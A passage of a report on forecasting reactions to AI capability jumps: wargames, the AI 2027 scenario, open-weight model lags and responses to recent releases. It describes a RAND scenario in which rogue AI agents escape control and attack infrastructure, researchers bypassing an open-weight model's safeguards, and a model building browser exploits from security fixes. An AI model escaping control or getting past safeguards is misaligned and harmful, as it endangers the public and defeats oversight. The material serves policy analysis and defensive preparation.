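| Lipp: consternation if another country is first in space | Public reaction | Right | No date given |
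| Franck and colleagues: an informed public might oppose bombing cities | Public reaction | Probably wrong | None given |
| Carty: telephones help to unite the world | Long-run social effect | Wrong | None given |

Seven of the nine forecasts had the direction right, but only one of the five that can be checked for speed or scale was close. The errors in speed went in both directions. American analysts expected the Soviet bomb too late and Soviet missiles far too early. Their surprise at the 1949 bomb test may have contributed to the second error.

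The good record on direction is less impressive than it looks. A forecast of direction usually has only two possible answers, and in several of these cases hardly anyone defended the wrong one. In 1946, for example, people disagreed about when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb, but few thought it never would. A forecast with no date also has unlimited time to come true. When either direction was plausible, as with social change during the pandemic, scientists did no better than chance.

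Rivals' first reactions were easier to foresee, at least in outline, than long-run social effects. A rival that can copy an important technology usually tries to, and a government that feels humiliated usually spends money. The form of the response was much harder to foresee, and none of these forecasters predicted anything like NASA or the education act. The comparison is a little unfair to the social forecasts, because they looked further ahead and concerned things that nobody can measure well. But Bell's forecast of the network also looked decades ahead, and it succeeded, so the longer horizon cannot fully explain the difference.

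These cases provide very little evidence about misuse. In 1975 the CIA listed nuclear terrorists among possible future actors, and half a century later no terrorist group has built a bomb. That doesn't show the risk was small, because the chance may have been substantial or the precautions may have worked.

### Why these cases flatter the forecasters

These nine forecasts are a small sample, and they were not drawn at random. Historians write about nuclear weapons and Sputnik because governments reacted so strongly to them. AI Impacts' catalogue of jumps also includes record-breaking ships and buildings, most of which governments ignored. Someone who studied only the famous cases would therefore expect a dramatic response far too often. Nuclear weapons and Sputnik also involved the same two countries in the same rivalry, so they are not really independent tests.

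The forecasts that survive are not a fair sample either. Suppose one forecast in ten was right, and that historians quote the right ones five times as often as the wrong ones. The share of right forecasts in the history books would then be

$$\frac{0.1 \times 5}{0.1 \times 5 + 0.9 \times 1} \approx 36\%$$

RAND quotes Lipp's sentence because it came true. Had he predicted in 1947 that the public would be indifferent, few people would look up his forecast. The Franck Report is also much better known than the opinion of Leslie Groves, the general who ran the Manhattan Project, who thought the Soviet Union might need up to 20 years to build a bomb. An official in 1945 could have consulted both forecasts and had good reason to trust either man. Wrong forecasts can also be remembered selectively, because people enjoy quoting experts who were spectacularly wrong. Preece owes much of his fame outside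 engineering to his remark about messenger boys. Pool's collection is the best protection against both problems because he searched for forecasts on a subject before judging them, but he could find only those that people had written down and libraries had kept.

Hindsight makes reactions to technology shocks look more predictable than they were. In 1972 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's upcoming visits to China and the Soviet Union. After the visits, they asked the same students to recall their estimates. Most remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. Nobody appears to have written before October 1957 that the United States would respond to Sputnik by creating a space agency, though that response now seems obvious.

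## Scenario exercises and wargames about the aftermath

A scenario exercise is a written or role-played account of how events might unfold from a stated starting point. It is one way to come up with possibilities that forecasters haven't considered. A forecaster in 1956, for example, could not have put a probability on a civilian space agency if the idea had never occurred to her. A forecast gives one well-defined event a probability, and the outcome helps show how good the forecaster's judgment was. Scenarios join many events into a story, usually without probabilities, and can be useful even if none of those events happen. Each added detail makes the story easier to picture but less likely to come true as a whole.

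### How people make scenarios

Some scenarios, such as *AI 2027*, are a single written story. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote it by starting from the present and repeatedly asking what would happen next until they reached an ending. They then discarded the draft and started again, and did this many times. They drew on about 25 role-playing exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Unlike most scenario writers, they said they aimed for predictive accuracy, so it is fair to check their story against events.

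Other groups start from a few uncertainties and work out a story for each combination. *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the Brussels think tank CFG, uses two: whether AI research automates itself quickly or progress levels off, and whether one developer dominates or many compete. It has five main scenarios, each with two endings.

In a third method, the Delphi study, experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and then answer again, usually until their views converge. In a variant called a Policy Delphi, the organisers try to bring out disagreements instead. For *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues invited 203 specialists in European AI policy to a two-round Policy Delphi in 2024, and 29 answered at least one round. The respondents rated how probable and how desirable possible policies were, and thought that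 some of the policies they most wanted, such as giving citizens a larger role, were among the less likely. Asking for separate ratings is useful because people easily confuse what they hope for with what they expect. However, a Brier score requires numerical probabilities, and the respondents gave answers like "likely" and "very unlikely".

In a role-played crisis, people have to react to events and to one another on the spot. This method most closely resembles the aftermath of a capability jump, and RAND has used it the most.

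### RAND's "Day After" exercises

RAND developed its "Day After" format to study nuclear weapons. The exercises start after the event has happened, so players don't have to guess when it will occur. In those described in Millot, Molander and Wilson's *"The Day After..." Study* (1993), teams learned that someone had used a nuclear weapon against the United States, an ally or a neutral country, and had to agree on a response. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes a later version about attacks on information systems, in which people from the telecommunications industry played alongside security officials.

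The organisation now uses the format for advanced AI, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports hundreds of simulations so far. Three published reports with the main title *Infinite Potential* cover 20 of them.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes exercises in which 10 to 16 people spend two hours playing the president's most senior security advisers, without preparation. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present. An expert briefs the players, they debate what to recommend, and then a second briefing changes the situation, usually for the worse. Note-takers record what the players argued about and what they wished they had.

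In the Robot Insurgency scenario, which RAND ran four times in 2025, a cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading around the world.

The players' advice depended mainly on whom they blamed. Those who suspected China considered the attack an act of war and wanted to move forces to deter China from acting elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, the players wanted an international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. A government could hardly prepare to fight China while asking for its close cooperation. Players also found some measures that made sense whoever was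 responsible, such as isolating data centres that the attackers might have entered.

Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, and Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, report similar splits in two other scenarios.

| Scenario | Runs | What the players learned | What their advice depended on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | A cyberattack of unknown origin turns out to be the work of rogue AI agents | Who was to blame |
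| Two Moonshots | 6 | China plans to spend $200 billion to reach artificial general intelligence within a year; then an American company says it has got there and asks for government support | Whether being first brings a lasting advantage, and whether China or unsafe AI is the greater danger |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | An AI-designed virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while states and other groups race to get similar weapons | Whether AI transforms biological threats or only adds to them, and whether to restrict AI models or pursue particular groups |

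These splits are a problem for anyone who expects to forecast a government's reaction from the event alone. The forecaster also has to predict what officials will believe about it:

$$P(\text{reaction}) = \sum_{\text{beliefs}} P(\text{belief}) \times P(\text{reaction} \mid \text{belief})$$

Suppose there is a 70% chance that the United States would send forces towards Taiwan if officials blamed China for an attack, and a 10% chance otherwise (the numbers are invented). If there is a 40% chance that officials blame China, the chance of deployment is 34%. If the chance that they blame China falls to 10%, the chance of deployment falls to 16%, although the attack is the same.

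The exercises are weaker evidence about how often real officials would choose each option. RAND has not published counts of the players' choices, and its staff adjusted the Robot Insurgency scenario between runs. Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places in those four games, and analysts from RAND and other research organisations filled the rest. The players also knew that nobody would die if they were wrong. Smith and colleagues mostly use the results to find gaps in preparation. For example, players doubted that the government could shut down dangerous robots and vehicles across the country, or that anyone had a plan to do so.

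### Games that start before the jump

Intelligence Rising, a game developed by researchers in Britain and the United States, begins before the capability jump. Teams play governments and technology companies, choose policies and research projects each turn, and may cause the jump themselves. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of people who ran 43 games over four years. Races between the teams tended to make the game's world unstable. Players often negotiated international agreements but struggled to maintain them, and cyberattacks and unexpected crises could change who was ahead.

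These games have human opponents who adapt, which the Freeciv experiments lacked. But the 43 games are not independent evidence about the world, because they share a designer's assumptions about how many resources research takes, how much a lead is worth and how easily a team can steal. If those assumptions make racing attractive, players will race. The findings are also the facilitators' impressions of recurring patterns, and a facilitator who expects a race may notice races more readily.

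At Threshold 2030, a two-day conference in Boston in October 2024, participants wrote about scenarios instead of playing roles. Convergence Analysis, a research organisation, and Metaculus brought together 30 economists, AI policy experts and professional forecasters. The participants received three descriptions of AI in 2030: improved versions of 2024's chatbots, systems better than people at 95% of well-defined tasks, and systems better than people at all work that depends on thinking. They wrote about the society that might result from each, and then five groups drew diagrams of how AI would affect matters such as productivity and inequality.

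The participants' responses to the third description included unemployment as high as 40% and governments paying everyone a basic income. When they then forecast 2030 according to their own beliefs about AI progress, they expected much less dramatic changes. They predicted 9% fewer programmers, 6% more physicians, a rise of about 2% in global unemployment and little change in labour's share of income.

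Both sets of answers can be right if the third description is unlikely. Suppose a participant expected unemployment to rise by two percentage points on average, but by 35 points (from about 5% to 40%) if AI surpassed people at all such work. She could give that outcome at most a 6% chance (2 ÷ 35), even if she expected no rise in any other case. Many participants probably didn't make this calculation. Their stories and forecasts came from separate exercises, and a reader who saw only the stories would think they expected upheaval by 2030.

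### *AI 2027* as a test

*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, from mid-2025. It makes claims about what AI can do and about how governments, the public and competitors respond, so readers can compare the two kinds of claims.

The claims about capability are easier to check. Lifland and Kokotajlo, two of the scenario's five writers, graded those for 2025 and found that progress averaged about 65% of the predicted pace, with wide variation between measures. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-Bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by the middle of the year. The actual best score was 74.5%, a gain less than a fifth as large as predicted. Time horizons for coding grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the group's original model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the graph the group had published, which contained an error. OpenAI's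 annualised revenue, a rough measure of diffusion, was about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion.

The scenario contains few reactions in 2025, so this grading is only a weak test of how well it predicted them. In the clearest case, Kokotajlo and colleagues had imagined the other American companies three to nine months behind the leader, but Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated the real gap at zero to two months.

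The fullest outside assessment of the later claims is FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (April 2026). FutureSearch, a forecasting company, contributed to the scenario's original timeline forecast, so it is not entirely independent, but it had expected slower progress than Kokotajlo and colleagues did. It was struck by how closely relations between the American government and AI companies resembled those in the scenario. The table combines both assessments with Kokotajlo and colleagues' original dates.

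| Kind of claim | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Training AI to code also makes it a good hacker (late 2025) | Anthropic reported this of its Mythos model in April 2026 |
| Competitors | Other American companies are 3–9 months behind (late 2025) | 0–2 months behind |
| Competitors | The leading company keeps a dangerous model to itself (January 2027) | Anthropic limited Mythos to about 40 organisations in April 2026, but published its test results |
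| Government | The Pentagon contracts directly with the leading company (late 2026) | Anthropic signed a $200 million contract in July 2025 |
| Government | The company sidelines or fires staff who sympathise with AI safety, under a Pentagon contract (May 2027) | The Pentagon labelled Anthropic itself a "supply chain risk" in February 2026, and a judge blocked the move |
| Foreign rival | China begins to merge its AI research into one national effort (mid-2026) | No public sign of it by April 2026 |
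| Public | 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington (late 2026) | Neither assessment covers this |

Several of the reactions in *AI 2027* arrived earlier than the scenario predicted, while most capabilities arrived later. This fits poorly with a story in which each reaction follows from a capability. In the scenario, the government tightens its control after China steals a powerful model. In reality, the Pentagon pressured Anthropic because the company refused to remove limits on how the military could use its models. Someone who had forecast "pressure on the leading lab, given a theft" could not have scored that forecast, because the pressure came without a theft.

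Some of the similarities are also loose. One involves the Defense Production Act, which gives the president emergency powers over industry. In the scenario, officials consider using it to take data centres from smaller companies and give them to OpenBrain. In 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use it to make Anthropic drop its restrictions. FutureSearch counts this as a parallel, but a company that had prepared for the first use would have been little better prepared for the second.

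FutureSearch also noted how little China had done compared with its role in the scenario. In April 2026 it was slightly early to call that a failed prediction, because the scenario's merger does not start until mid-2026. Outsiders could also easily miss secret cooperation between Chinese companies.

The larger problem is that nobody has counted the predicted reactions that failed to occur. FutureSearch acknowledges that it cannot measure how many of the story's details were right. The story contains hundreds of details, so a reader who looks for matches will find some. *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* describes an independent project that could help. It gives each prediction a page listing the evidence for and against, and one of six grades from "confirmed" to "not yet testable". Most of the scenario's government reactions fall in 2027, so a fair count is not yet possible.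 For now, the capability predictions have a numerical grade, while the support for the reaction predictions is mostly their resemblance to real events, which is much weaker evidence of forecasting skill.

AI Futures Project published a second long scenario, *AI 2040*, on 9 July 2026, according to Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* In it, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group considers this plan plausible enough to aim for but calls it a recommendation, not a prediction, so it would not be a forecasting error if the governments did something else. One reader objected that the story leaves out an obvious political possibility, in which the American government takes over the AI companies. That criticism is reasonable even of a recommendation, because a plan should allow for what governments might do instead of following it.

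### What detailed stories do to probabilities

Tetlock warned about scenarios in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), long before these exercises. In his experiments, specialists considered possible futures for countries such as Canada and Japan. When they broke the possibilities into more specific stories and judged each one, their probabilities rose to a total of more than one, as in his study of the Cuban missile crisis. The experts he called foxes, who drew on many ideas and were usually the better forecasters, were more vulnerable to this than the hedgehogs, who held to one big theory, because foxes could imagine how almost any story might come true. Hedgehogs dismissed stories that did not fit their theory.

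An invented example shows how this could distort a forecast about AI. A forecaster starts with some expectations about the reactions to a jump, before thinking about details. She then imagines the government taking over a lab after a theft, a cyberattack or a war scare, and gives each of these three scenarios a 7% chance. She also thinks through several kinds of restriction.

| Government's reaction | Before | After imagining details | Rescaled to 100% |
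|---|---|---|---|
| No major action | 60% | 60% | 48% |
| New restrictions | 30% | 45% | 36% |
| Takeover of a lab | 10% | 21% | 17% |
| Total | 100% | 126% | 100%, apart from rounding |

Rescaling makes the probabilities sum to 100% but does not restore her original view. The takeover is still well above 10%, and inaction has lost 12 points because there is no exciting story to tell about it. Inaction has been the usual response to AI milestones, so scenarios probably make most forecasts less accurate. In a long scenario like *AI 2027*, errors also compound from one step to the next.

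Tetlock's experiments tested people who used scenarios to judge probabilities, but many planners use them to prepare plans. Sarma and colleagues point out that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They look for plausible scenarios that would have serious consequences and strain existing plans. In their experience, plans made for a hard case often also work in easier ones. Kokotajlo and colleagues defend their own work in a similar way, saying that writing out the whole story made them notice questions and connections they had missed.

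This reply is convincing for the RAND exercises. If nobody knows how to shut down compromised robots, that gap is worth discovering even if rogue AI agents never attack Los Angeles, because human hackers could take over the same machines. But a government can't decide from a scenario which gap to fix first. Better biological surveillance, which was the top priority of the players in Viral Uplift, would compete for the same budget as backup controls for power stations, and choosing between them requires some estimate of how likely each disaster is. Players are poorly placed to make that estimate just after spending two hours playing through one of the disasters.

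### Attaching probabilities to scenarios

In spring 2023 Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, tried to combine the two methods. About 20 forecasters and subject experts met for two days. The organisers gave them four possible worlds of 2030, which differed in how suddenly advanced AI arrived, how many developers had it, and whether companies and countries cooperated. The participants then worked in four steps:

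1. They listed developments that would push events towards each world.
2. They ranked these and kept the most important twenty or so.
3. They identified actions by the US government or leading labs that might affect those developments.
4. They turned the results into forecasting questions and gave probabilities.

Participants estimated the probability of single events, so they didn't have to judge how likely a whole scenario was. One question asked for the chance that more than ten organisations would be at the forefront of AI in 2030, meaning that each had trained a model with at least a tenth of the computing power used for the first transformative AI. The median estimate was 51% or 68%, depending on policies for AI hardware. Governments need estimates like this 17-point difference to compare policies.

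However, only five or six people answered each question on average, and Metaculus described the forecasts as having low to moderate resilience, meaning that new information or more discussion could easily change them. As with other conditional pairs, at most one of the two forecasts can ever be checked against a real outcome.

One of the groups also wrote a story in which OpenAI develops GPT-5 in mid-2025, terrorists use a similar model in 2026 to blackmail politicians in five countries, and the scandal leads to a treaty that limits the training of large models. OpenAI did release GPT-5 in August 2025, very close to the date the group had predicted two years earlier. But the treaty also depended on China being at least five years behind and not yet having a model as good as GPT-4. That assumption about China was already wrong by January 2025, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had released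 R1, which Kokotajlo and colleagues describe as competitive with an OpenAI model only a month older.

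## How fast new capabilities spread

How fast a capability spreads should be one of the easier parts of an aftermath to forecast from base rates, because researchers now regularly measure gaps like the one between American and Chinese models. But a capability can spread in three ways, each with its own lag: a rival lab matches it, an open-weight model matches it, or people and firms start using it widely.

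### Rival labs

Leading labs usually catch up with one another within weeks or a few months. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed it on that scale 103 days later, and OpenAI moved back ahead 23 days after that. In February 2026, Google took 14 days to pass OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, and OpenAI moved back ahead after another 14 days. Some of these leads are smaller than the margin of error, so the exact day counts are not very informative.

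A jump may be harder to match than an ordinary release. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at hacking, and the think tank CFR relayed a report that OpenAI was about six months behind. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same month. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later compared the two models in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). On difficult hacking puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 70.5% and Mythos Preview 65.6%, a difference within the margin of error. On building attacks from known flaws in the Chrome browser, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% and Mythos Preview 57.2%. A forecast of whether a rival would match Mythos Preview within 90 days would therefore have depended on which test was used.

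### Open-weight models

To measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's own service, researchers usually look backwards. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes the day an open-weight model's parameters became public and finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high:

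$$\text{lag} = \text{open model's release date} - \text{first date a closed model reached its score}$$

By this measure, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. The lag was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 95 for Kimi K3, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo. After a release, the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, and its lag had grown to 93 days.

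Epoch AI instead averages the gap over every day in a period. It found a lag of four months from January to May 2026, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. Its test is lenient, because an open-weight model counts as having caught up unless the closed model is better by a statistically significant margin. If the open-weight model has to score higher, the lag is six months.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a similar lag for open models, 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Closed models' task length doubles every 5.5 months, so they can handle tasks $2^{4.4/5.5} \approx 1.74$ times as long as open models can.

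Results differ widely between tests, which these averages don't show. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the blogger yaroslavvb, used a popular index of mostly public benchmarks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used the institute's own hacking tests and found lags of four to seven months in 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI tested a broader range of abilities. The table shows how far behind two Chinese open-weight models were at release.

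| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Public index (yaroslavvb) | 2.2 months | 3.4 months |
| Overall ability (CAISI) | About 8 months | About 6 months |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | 5 months | 4 months |
| Simulated attack on a company network (AISI) | More than 7 months | Just under 7 months |

Public benchmarks probably make open models' lag behind closed ones look too short, because developers can tune their models to them. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit this pattern. The model scored 91.4% on a public set of science questions, about the same as Anthropic's Opus 4.8, but 41.7% to Opus's 60.7% on a private test of translating programs between languages. Closed labs may also have reached a given score with an unreleased model months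 before outsiders could measure it, which would make the true lag longer.

Looking back to the first closed model that matched an open-weight model's score can also understate the lag, most of all after a jump. Suppose the best closed score rises from 300 to 340 in one release, and a month later an open-weight model scores 305. The first closed model to reach 305 was the one that scored 340, so the measured lag is one month, even though the open-weight model is still 35 points behind. Something like this may have happened with Llama 3.1 405B, whose 71-day lag is counted from the release of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The research firm SemiAnalysis, using other benchmarks, found that open-weight models caught up with GPT-4o only in December 2024, seven months after its release.

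The lag between open-weight models and the frontier has not followed a steady trend that forecasters could extend. On yaroslavvb's index, it peaked at nearly ten months in December 2024, then fell to between two and three and a half months. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* used a similar plot to predict that open-weight models would reach the frontier on that date. Raschka measured a 93-day lag the same day.

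### The chance of a match within a year

Suppose a closed model makes a jump today, and a forecaster wants the chance that an open-weight model will match its score within 12 months. All five of Raschka's lags are shorter than that, so Laplace's rule gives (5 + 1) ÷ (5 + 2), or 86%. The 23 record-setting releases on yaroslavvb's list all had lags under ten months, so the same rule gives 24 ÷ 25, or 96%. But 86% is the more sensible starting point, because many of those releases came from the same few developers within a short time and are far from independent.

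Those lags mostly reflect ordinary progress. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking. If open-weight models stay on their own trend, they have to make up those seven months as well as the usual lag. Adding seven months to Raschka's five lags gives 277 to 388 days. Four of the five are under a year, so Laplace's rule gives a 5 ÷ 7, or 71%, chance that the next lag will be too.

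| Assumption | Match within 6 months | Match within 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Developers copy a jump as fast as ordinary progress | 86% | 86% |
| Open-weight models must also make up seven months | 14% | 71% |

A forecaster who finds the two assumptions equally plausible would put the chance of a match at 79% within a year and 50% within six months. The one-year forecast is useful under either assumption, but the six-month forecast depends almost entirely on which one is used. Both forecasts are for public benchmarks. On private benchmarks, adding seven months to the usual lag of eight to ten months would make a match within a year unlikely.

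Mythos Preview is one test of such forecasts. According to MLex, Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, warned that open-weight models would probably match Mythos Preview's hacking ability in a matter of months. By mid-September the Chinese company Z.ai had released the weights of GLM-5.3. Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks by itself, as Mythos Preview could. Catching up took about five months, so Strait was right about the ability. The two models' scores may still have differed, since Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds that GLM-5.3 trailed the closed frontier by more than five months.

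### Wide use

Useful technologies have often taken decades to spread through whole economies. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries and reports that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average. The lag was more than a century for steamships and other motor ships, around a decade and a half for personal computers and under a decade for the internet. Because lags have shortened for newer technologies, the 45-year average would be a poor base rate for AI, and the trend is a better guide.

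Comin and Hobijn's lag ends when a technology arrives in a country, which can be long before most people there use it. Chatbots arrived unusually fast because anyone with an internet connection could try one. When AI will arrive in a country is easier to forecast than how much people there will use it.

In surveys by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, about 55% of American adults under 65 used generative AI in August 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT came out. The comparable figures after three years were about 30% for the internet and 20% for personal computers. But people used generative AI for only about 6% of their working hours.

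Firms have adopted AI more slowly. According to Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, the share of EU firms with at least ten workers that use AI rose from 8% in 2023 to 13.5% in 2024 and 20% in 2025. If the share keeps rising at the same rate, it will reach half in 2030. If it instead follows a logistic curve, the S-shape that adoption often follows, and nearly all firms eventually adopt AI, it will reach half around 2028. Three years of data are too few to show which projection is right. The data also don't distinguish a firm that uses AI once a month from one that has rebuilt its business around it.

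### Whether use must stay slow

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will still spread slowly however capable the models become. They distinguish four stages: inventing a method, turning it into products, getting individuals to adopt those products, and changing organisations to use them well. A better model speeds up the first stage, but the others depend on people. A hospital has to check whether a tool is reliable with its own patients, train its staff, satisfy regulators and settle who is liable for mistakes. Economists expect modest growth for similar reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that in 2024 about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with at most 3.5% of working hours.

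The argument is strongest for hospitals, courts and other places where mistakes can do serious harm. It is weaker if AI can do some of the adapting, by rewriting old software or training staff, because better models would then speed up the later stages too.

Some evidence from 2026 suggests that slow adoption by organisations is not the main constraint everywhere. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. If slow adoption were the main limit, suppliers should have spare capacity. But a few heavy users could account for much of the demand, so this does not show that AI is spreading widely. METR also estimates that AI has considerably sped up Anthropic's research. This is a different kind of evidence, because a lab can change its own work without waiting for anyone else.

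The strongest evidence concerns misuse. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 attacked six recent versions of the Firefox browser. Firefox's developer, Mozilla, publishes the code for a security fix before the update reaches users. With about $1,000 of computing, the model worked out the flaw from the fix and built an attack that could steal passwords from anyone who opened a web page. A criminal who wanted to do the same would not need a regulator's approval or a retrained workforce.

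Narayanan and Kapoor can therefore be right that most of the economy adopts AI slowly, even if misuse spreads quickly. If they are right, the danger is greater, because most defenders are organisations that adopt it slowly.

### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time between a dangerous capability's first appearance and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. During this time, defenders know what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Training the best model in the world keeps getting more expensive, but reproducing any fixed level of ability quickly gets cheaper. Toner says work that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. Permanently preventing everyone from reaching a given level of ability would require increasingly intrusive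 surveillance, so she would rather use the delay to prepare. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) likewise urges governments to prepare society as well as restrict the models.

A buffer can be longer than the lag if people see the capability coming:

$$\text{time to prepare} = \text{warning before first appearance} + \text{lag to wide availability}$$

Toner proposes testing models for early signs of dangerous abilities, to lengthen the warning before a capability appears, and delaying open releases, to lengthen the lag before it spreads. Defenders can count on only the lag, because the warning depends on forecasting when the capability will appear.

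Defenders can use a forecast of the lag to judge which projects they can finish in time. Suppose a hacking ability will reach open-weight models in four to seven months (AISI's range), with every time in that range equally likely. A three-month campaign to update vulnerable software will finish in time. A five-month project has a 67% chance of finishing in time if it starts immediately, but only 33% if officials spend the first month deciding. Building a vaccine industry that can respond to any new virus takes years, so that work has to begin before the jump. The short end of the forecast matters more than the median because being ready early does much less harm than being ready late.

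Anthropic tried to give defenders time to prepare by limiting access to Mythos Preview, and Fasano and colleagues report that selected defenders used that time to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. The Firefox experiment shows that finding flaws is not enough, because each published fix can help an attacker with a capable model unless updates reach users faster.

### What could break the pattern

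Labs that withhold their best models could make the lag longer and harder to measure. Open-weight developers may depend partly on distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 far below the newest closed models at hacking, although Raschka puts it only 95 days behind overall. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the difference. If so, rivals would take longer to match a model whose answers they cannot collect. Closed labs may also have an advantage because they can train their models directly on user feedback, according to Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026).

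Open-weight developers can also choose to delay a release. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai at first shared GLM-5.3 only with selected partners, and they quote a researcher who believed it was the first Chinese lab to publicly give safety as a reason for such a delay. The delay lasted weeks at most. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, could bypass the model's safeguards at least 64% of the time with simple techniques. AISI also warns that users can remove the safeguards from any open-weight model.

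The buffer could disappear if someone found a way to make existing models much more capable, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 on ARC-AGI-3 by changing two settings. If a similar trick made open-weight models better at hacking, anyone who had already downloaded one could use the trick the day it became public.

A shortage of computing power could hold back firms that want to run AI all day for thousands of employees, but it would do little to stop a single attacker. AISI estimates that one long attempt at its simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

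## What followed four recent AI jumps

Governments, rival labs and investors have reacted to several sudden advances in AI. Four of the best known are ChatGPT (30 November 2022), DeepSeek R1 (20 January 2025), Claude Mythos Preview (7 April 2026) and the weaknesses in cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December 2026.

Only Mythos Preview clearly fits the definition of a capability jump, since Epoch AI measured how far ahead of the trend it was. ChatGPT was an easier way to use a kind of model that OpenAI already sold to programmers, and R1 roughly matched an OpenAI model at a far lower price. Nobody outside the two labs can yet measure the advance in cryptography, because the labs are withholding their methods.

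### ChatGPT

Rival companies reacted within ten weeks. Google announced a chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, 68 days after ChatGPT came out. The next day, Microsoft announced a version of Bing that used OpenAI's technology. Google had been building conversational models for years without releasing them widely, so it already had technology it could use, as the US Army's rocket team did after Sputnik.

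On 22 March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading lab announced a pause. Elon Musk signed while he was setting up his own AI company.

Governments moved at very different speeds. Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data on 30 March, 120 days after the release, and ChatGPT was back in Italy within a month. China published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023 and put binding ones into force on 15 August, after 258 days. The European Union took much longer:

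| Date | Step in the EU's AI Act |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the law, with no rules for general-purpose models |
| 6 December 2022 | National governments agree a position that includes such models |
| 14 June 2023 | The European Parliament adds duties for developers of models like the one behind ChatGPT |
| 9 December 2023 | Negotiators agree on a final deal |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties for general-purpose models begin to apply |
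| 2 August 2026 | The Commission gains the power to enforce them |

EU governments agreed on their position on the AI Act six days after ChatGPT came out, following months of drafting. General-purpose models were therefore already on the agenda, although ChatGPT almost certainly made the final rules stricter. Someone who forecast in December 2022 that the Act would cover these models would have been right, but ChatGPT was at most part of the reason.

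Investors reacted more to specific news than to the release. Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value on 8 February 2023, after people noticed a factual error in an advertisement for Bard. In May, the homework-help company Chegg lost nearly half its value in a day after it said ChatGPT was hurting its growth.

People most feared that AI would be misused to flood the 2024 elections with fake videos and recordings. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024*, based on a survey of about 1,500 experts, ranked false information as the most severe global risk of the next two years, partly because of AI. Kapoor and Narayanan later examined deepfakes that *WIRED* had collected from around the world. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), they judged that half involved no intent to deceive, and that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply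 without AI. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers had identified around that year's major elections.

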